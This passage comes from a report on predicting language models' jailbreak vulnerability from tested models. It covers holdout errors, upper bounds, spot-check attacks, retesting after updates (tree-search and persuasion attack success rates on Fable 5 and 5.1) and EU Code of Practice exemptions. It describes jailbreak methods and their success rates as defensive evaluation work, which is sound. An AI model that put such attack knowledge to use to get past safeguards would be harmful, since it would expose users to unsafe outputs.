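Some models are too unlike the tested ones for a useful forecast. To find a sensible limit, a tester can hold out each known model in turn, forecast its results from the others, and compare the error with its distance to the nearest remaining model. If errors become too large beyond some distance, the tester should run the full test on any new model further away than that, instead of forecasting its results. The tester shouldn't fall back on the overall average, because that forecast would also be unsupported.

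Testers should judge how similar models are by their results, not just their provider. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models whose scores most closely tracked the new model's, their predictions became significantly worse. Removing the other models from the new model's provider had no significant effect by their strict criterion, although the effect was close to significant on one of two error measures.

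Testers can make their remaining forecasts more accurate by withholding the ones they expect to be least reliable. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos ranked their benchmark predictions by expected reliability, the median error was 3.1 points for the most trusted 60% and 1.8 points for the most trusted 20%. A tester would have to check whether the same ranking method identifies reliable attack forecasts.

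For the forecasts that remain, an interval is more useful than a single number. A forecast of 4% with an upper limit of 6% might justify a low priority, while the same forecast with an upper limit of 30% would not. A simple way to get an upper limit is to forecast each of n known models as if it were new and record how far each forecast fell short. Adding the largest shortfall to the new forecast gives a limit that holds with a probability of at least

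n / (n + 1),

provided the new model resembles a random draw from the same population. Nine models are enough for 90%.

Skipping several attack families requires much more data. To be 90% confident that the limits for 20 families all hold, a tester can allow each one a 0.5% chance of failing, which takes 199 models under this method. Helm and colleagues had complete results for 79. The largest shortfall among 199 models could be so large that the limit wouldn't justify skipping anything. A new vendor's first model also isn't a random draw from the old population, so even a carefully computed limit can fail.

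### Always running some direct tests

Running a few real attacks on the new model helps catch mistakes that no interval accounts for. In the example with 25 susceptible models in 100, suppose the tester makes ten attempts on each model the classifier cleared. If every susceptible model has an ASR of at least 30% on these attacks and the attempts are independent, the tester will see at least one success on about 97% of the susceptible models that the classifier missed.

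A tester is much less likely to find a weakness if it lies in only one of ten attack families and the tester tries each family once. If attacks in that family succeed 30% of the time, the chance of finding the weakness is 30%. Trying each family five times would raise the chance to 83% but take 50 attempts. The tests should also cover each attack surface, since a model that resists hostile text in a tool's output may still follow it in a tool's description.

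Testers should look at these results on their own before combining them with the forecast, because a very confident class average can outweigh even five successes in ten attempts, as in the earlier partial pooling example. A surprising number of successes is a reason to discard the profile and run the full test.

### Dating the profile and retesting

Franco also tested Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, with two of the attack types. The persuasion attack rewrites the request once to make it sound more acceptable and doesn't adjust it based on the model's reply.

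| Model | Tree search | Persuasion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 8.2% |

A tester who applied Fable 5's record to Fable 5.1 would have expected persuasion to succeed about 33 times in 7,826 attempts, but it succeeded 597 times. Other weaknesses shrank. For example, tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Because some rates rose and others fell, raising or lowering the whole profile by a fixed amount would not have corrected it.

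The size of the change is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacker model to write the persuasive prompts for Fable 5.1, and some of the increase could come from better writing. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates more evenly, and wouldn't explain why child-safety attacks became less effective. But only retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, and Franco trusts the direction of the change more than its size.

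A low attack success rate can also be an unreliable basis for a profile if the model often doesn't reply. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the prompts in these two attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often on both models (9.7% and 10.1%). If an update made a model like Fable 5 reply more often, its attack success rate could rise even if its answers were no less safe.

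Every profile should list the date, the exact model version, the system prompt, the filters, the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge. Without these details, a later tester can't tell which parts of it still apply. Franco recommends a new assessment for each model version and each category of harm, and concludes that it isn't safe to reuse an old assessment after a minor update.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists other changes that should lead to a new assessment. Companies must update an advanced model's safety report when they have good reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how products use the model, and a serious incident involving a similar model. Better evaluation methods can also be a reason to update. For a vulnerability profile,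 that would include a stronger attack. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

### Relying on another model's assessment under EU rules

The same Code contains the exemption, described in the first section, for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce that law, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

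According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. An older model can therefore qualify without a full assessment under the Code, as long as the company has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code presumes that a company knows its own models well enough to use them as references. It presumes the same for other models if the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. A company could in principle use a competitor's model, but it would rarely have that much information. This strict requirement fits the evidence that knowing a model's vendor is a poor guide to which weaknesses it shares with other models. Even full knowledge of a model's training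 may not be enough, as Chang and colleagues' repeated training runs showed.

A model gets the status separately for each type of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. This fits the evidence that Fable 5.1 became more vulnerable in some areas and less in others.

The requirement that the new model score no higher than the reference on capability benchmarks is less useful for predicting jailbreaks. It makes sense for the dangers the Code covers, because a less capable model can give less help to someone building a weapon. But the curves of Panfilov and colleagues show that a less capable model can be easier to jailbreak, so a new model could meet the requirement and still be more vulnerable than its reference.

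The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This condition covers the gap only partly, because a company that hadn't attacked the new model might not have looked for such a difference. The Code separately requires companies to test how well their safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, and a model's "similarly safe" status removes the need for outside evaluators but not for the company's own tests. The condition is much stronger if the company runs those tests on the new model instead of reusing the reference model's results.

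The Code doesn't specify how wide its required safety margin should be. It would probably have to be wide, because Helm and colleagues' best five-probe forecasts were off by about 11 points on average.

The exemptions remove several of the checks most likely to reveal that a company wrongly judged two models to be similar. The company doesn't have to get an outside evaluation before release, give independent evaluators free access afterwards, send the AI Office a report update every six months or publish a summary of the report. It must still monitor the model and update the report if it finds good reason to, so the company is largely responsible for discovering its own mistake.
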